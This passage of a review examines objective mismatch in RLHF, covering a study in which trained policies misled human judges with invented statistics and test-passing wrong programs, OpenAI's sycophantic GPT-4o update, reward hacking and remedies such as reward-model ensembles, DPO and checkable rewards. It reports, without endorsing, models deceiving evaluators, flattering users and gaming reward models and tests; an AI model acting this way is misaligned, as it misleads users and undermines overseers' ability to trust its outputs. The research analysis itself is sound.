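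They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with the passage at hand and three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three settings:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
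| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the policy supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including made-up statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs became harder to read but passed the judges' own tests more often. In one example, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

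These numbers need a large caveat. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in three minutes, and even before RLHF the judges were wrong over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More seriously, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in the training code. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The policy received only a short opening section. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

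Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. With the new policy and the old, shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. They did not repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings. The programming setup had similar flaws, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

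The original author they contacted defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, although the paper doesn't mention it. This defense is hard to accept for the policy, which could not have answered most of the questions honestly. The study still shows that people can approve of a policy more even when it is right no more often, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. If a reward model has no access to the facts, training against it will naturally reward arguments that merely sound good.

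### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

A clearer example from a working product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing.

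OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made this worse because it can favor agreeable answers.

The usual evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. The rollout finished on a Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

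The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the model's flattery because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training reward. If users rate flattery highly, a policy trained on their ratings will do well on a test that counts those ratings. Agreement between the reward and the evaluation is reassuring only if they don't share errors.

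OpenAI published no training curves or experiments that separate the effects of the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward contributed. There is also no evidence of overoptimization in the strict sense, and a change in the mix of rewards is enough to explain what happened. The case partly supports Lambert and Calandra's view that the link between policy training and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, since the rewards were the likely cause. But the bad model reached the public because of the gap in the evaluations.

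A model can also score well on evaluations and still fall short at real work, even when nobody has tampered with the reward. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of an earlier round of tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest that such gaps arise partly because benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself. These results are not evidence about RLHF, which is only one part of how these models were made.

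## The proposed remedies and what became of them

Engineers have several remedies for objective mismatch in robot control, but Lambert and Calandra warn that many of them won't carry over directly to RLHF, because a robot's environment supplies a true reward. An engineer who distrusts a dynamics model can run the controller and give more weight to the predictions that mattered to the robot's reward. A developer could in principle correct a reward model the same way, by training it on whatever improves the finished policy, but RLHF lacks a trustworthy measure of that policy.

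Most of the research directions that Lambert and Calandra propose concern the reward model. They call for better ways to train it and for tests of its consistency, calibration and resistance to attack. RewardBench 2, R-Align and harm-aware accuracy partly meet the need for such tests.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same responses. If each model makes different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will usually not fool the rest, and the disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

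`score = average − λ · variance`

Suppose five reward models score three responses, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 |
| Bad, fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The plain average ranks the second response above the good one, but both cautious scores rank the good one higher. No method catches the third response, because all the models make the same error in scoring it.

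Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' setup with public models, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in random seed. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither cautious score led to overoptimization, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. With PPO, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

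Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after similar tests with human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when scoring the same 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different responses more than half the time.

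Ensembles of reward models worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs, which made them more diverse. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. But pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times.

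Even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after PPO against an ensemble, lists made up roughly half of the policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about borderline cases, but that their members can all extrapolate the same way far from their training data.

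This test used the plain average of the five reward models' scores. Only three of the models led to as many lists when used alone, so a more cautious score might have reduced the lists somewhat. It would have done little about length, which grew with all five.

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to run as a single one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the parameters of several reward models, which leaves only one to run. In the paper's simplified model, if a fraction p of training runs learn to rely on a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging the parameters gives it p². A quirk that one run in five picks up then has a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2. But a feature that every run learns keeps a weight of 1, so a shared bias toward length would remain.

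In summarization experiments, a policy trained with a reward model made by averaging several others beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was PaLM-L, a Google language model that had also labeled the training data, so the test could not reveal PaLM-L's own biases. Averaging more models delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and peak performance was no higher with ten models than with six.

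The two approaches are hard to combine. Averaging parameters works only if the models share a pretraining run, but Eisenstein and colleagues got the best results from models that did not. Some of the later work reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025) aims at ensembles that need less computation, such as one shared model with several scoring heads. Because these heads share a model as well as a pretraining run, they should have even more errors in common.

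### Better preference data

Lambert and Calandra call the cost of good preference data a bottleneck for open research. The public datasets of 2023 included Anthropic's chat comparisons, Reddit content and the synthetic UltraFeedback dataset. Lambert and Calandra wanted researchers to find out why these datasets succeed and where they fall short before building new ones. Open data have since become broader. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, has more than 40,000 human-labeled comparisons covering science, programming and many languages.

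Annotator agreement gives a rough estimate of how accurate a reward model could be. Ramé and colleagues cite a rate of 72.6% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. If annotators either all agree on a comparison or choose at random, even a perfect reward model would match a new annotator only about 73% of the time. If all comparisons are equally hard, it would match about 84% of the time. Reward models' usual accuracy of 60 to 75% may therefore be close to the limit or well below it, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons.

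Aouad and colleagues' bound suggests that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would help only slowly. Pairwise choices also omit some information at any sample size. An even split between short and long answers could mean that annotators don't care about length, or that two groups of them have strong and opposite preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise data cannot identify such groups and that developers need rankings of at least three responses to do so.

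### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the reward model and the policy into one model. Its derivation starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, written here with a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1:

`policy(y|x) = start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)`

Solving for the reward gives:

`r(x, y) = β · log(policy(y|x) / start(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)`

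Nobody can compute Z(x), but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. A developer can then replace each score in the reward-model loss with the remaining term and train the policy directly on the comparisons. If two responses start out equally likely, fitting a 73% preference at β = 0.1 makes the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely as the other, the same ratio as in exact RLHF.

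Lambert and Calandra think DPO eases the mismatch between the reward model and the policy by tying their training together. It also makes the two harder to study separately, and the problems of choosing data and evaluating the result remain.

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO, which was supposed to ease it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of three sizes on summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much like the gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Runs with a weak KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of the data. The largest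 model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

A DPO policy still contains an implicit reward, given by the log ratio in the formula above. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between win rate and either this reward's accuracy or the training loss. Accuracy therefore remained only weakly related to policy quality after DPO merged the reward model and the policy.

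They attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which start out equally likely. One annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could be near zero while the policy almost always writes C, which no annotator has seen.

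PPO can also drift toward strange responses, but its reward model at least scores the policy's own responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a theorem on this difference. To be sure of reaching the best policy, methods that learn from a fixed dataset need data that cover the responses of every possible policy, while methods that sample from the current policy need data that cover only the best policy's responses. Some developers therefore run DPO in rounds and collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses between rounds.

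### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Developers can also use new comparisons to update a reward model that no longer suits its policy. Lambert and Calandra describe this as an outer loop around RLHF and warn that it adds a second source of feedback, which makes the objectives harder to design. OpenAI used such a loop with ChatGPT to reduce evasive and wordy answers.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, calculated how badly an outdated reward model can mislead. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's average reward is at most C · e. Here e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of data it was trained on, and C measures how far the policy has moved from those data:

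`C = √(average of (policy probability / training probability)²)`

The average is over the training distribution. Suppose 1% of training responses and 50% of the policy's responses have some feature, and nothing else has changed. C is then about 5, so a reward model with an error of 0.1 could mis-score the policy by 0.5 if all of its error falls on that 1%.

Because new human labels are expensive, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reused the old ones to retrain the reward model in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They gave more weight to comparisons between responses that the policy had become more likely to write. If one response in a pair has become twice as likely and the other three times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 6. They trained the policy on 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model with these weights, and repeated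 the process for two or three rounds. In each round, they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

A larger reward model both provided the labels and judged the results. On summarization, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with the new method. Gains on chat were about three points.

The reweighting may explain little of this. In a separate single run, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the changed KL penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from measuring the KL divergence from a newer policy. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, because the raw weights vary widely. A pair that had become a million times as likely would then count only about 1.4% more. Their main comparison doesn't include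 a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether the reweighting matters.

Two other proposals change how the policy uses the reward score. Value-guided sampling uses extra computation while the model answers, for example by searching through possible continuations and keeping those with high predicted reward. New optimizers such as GRPO can make training simpler. Neither corrects a wrong score, and a better search will more quickly find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

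### Evaluation with people

Developers often test a chat model by counting how many times judges prefer its answers to a rival model's. Lambert and Calandra object that developers can choose prompts that suit their own model and often don't publish them. The two researchers ask for human-centered tests that others can repeat.

Research on the remedies still falls short of this, because every win rate in this section came from another model acting as judge. Such judges are cheap and consistent, but they can share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used one judge trained on the same preference data as their reward models and another, PaLM 2, that was not, and PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking.

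Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena let visitors supply the prompts, which addresses part of the complaint. But a vote records only what a visitor liked, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update had also pleased users in testing. Epoch AI's 2026 test of models on its own staff's work comes closer to measuring usefulness. The test uses only Epoch's tasks and standards, so other groups would need to build their own versions.

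### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert and Calandra's review of related work has only a short paragraph on rewarding models for outputs that a program can check, a remedy that has since become central to training. By 2023, researchers were already rewarding models for code that ran without errors or passed unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a given input. For a math problem, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained with such rewards. The company avoided learned reward models because of the risk of reward hacking.

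A fixed check doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from old training data. If the evaluation uses the same kind of check, the reward and the evaluation measure the same thing. Developers then have something close to the true reward available in the cartpole experiments.

Passing a check is still a proxy for good work, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed with the policy they rewarded for passing two easy tests. More thorough tests reduce that problem, but a correct final answer can still follow from bad reasoning. How a developer adds up the checks also matters, as Shang and colleagues found when they gave partial credit for formatting.

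Checkable rewards may also favor the abilities that benchmarks already measure well, because benchmarks often rely on tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye noted. Training on similar tasks would improve benchmark scores without necessarily making models better at real work.

No program can reliably check whether a reply to a grieving person was kind or an essay was persuasive, so developers still use preferences for such tasks. DeepSeek trained R1 with program-checked rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Work on reward models such as R-Align continued in 2026 for the same reason.

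### The forecast about prompts

Lambert and Calandra predicted that solving objective mismatch would end the need for prompts such as "thinking step by step" and "take a deep breath", which people used at the time to get better answers. Ramé and colleagues, for instance, had PaLM-L reason in steps when it labeled their data. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write out their reasoning without being asked, and OpenAI advises developers that telling these models to think step by step is unnecessary.

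The prompt to reason became largely unnecessary, although the mismatch in RLHF remained unsolved. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, and the model learned to reason at greater length because that earned more reward. DeepSeek's training prompt still told the model to reason before answering. Preference-based training kept its old problems. For example, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update seven months after o1.

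Checked rewards arguably solved the mismatch for mathematics and programming, where step-by-step prompts had been especially useful. This is a reasonable defense of the forecast for those tasks, but it is not evidence that RLHF itself has improved, because checked rewards don't depend on human preferences.
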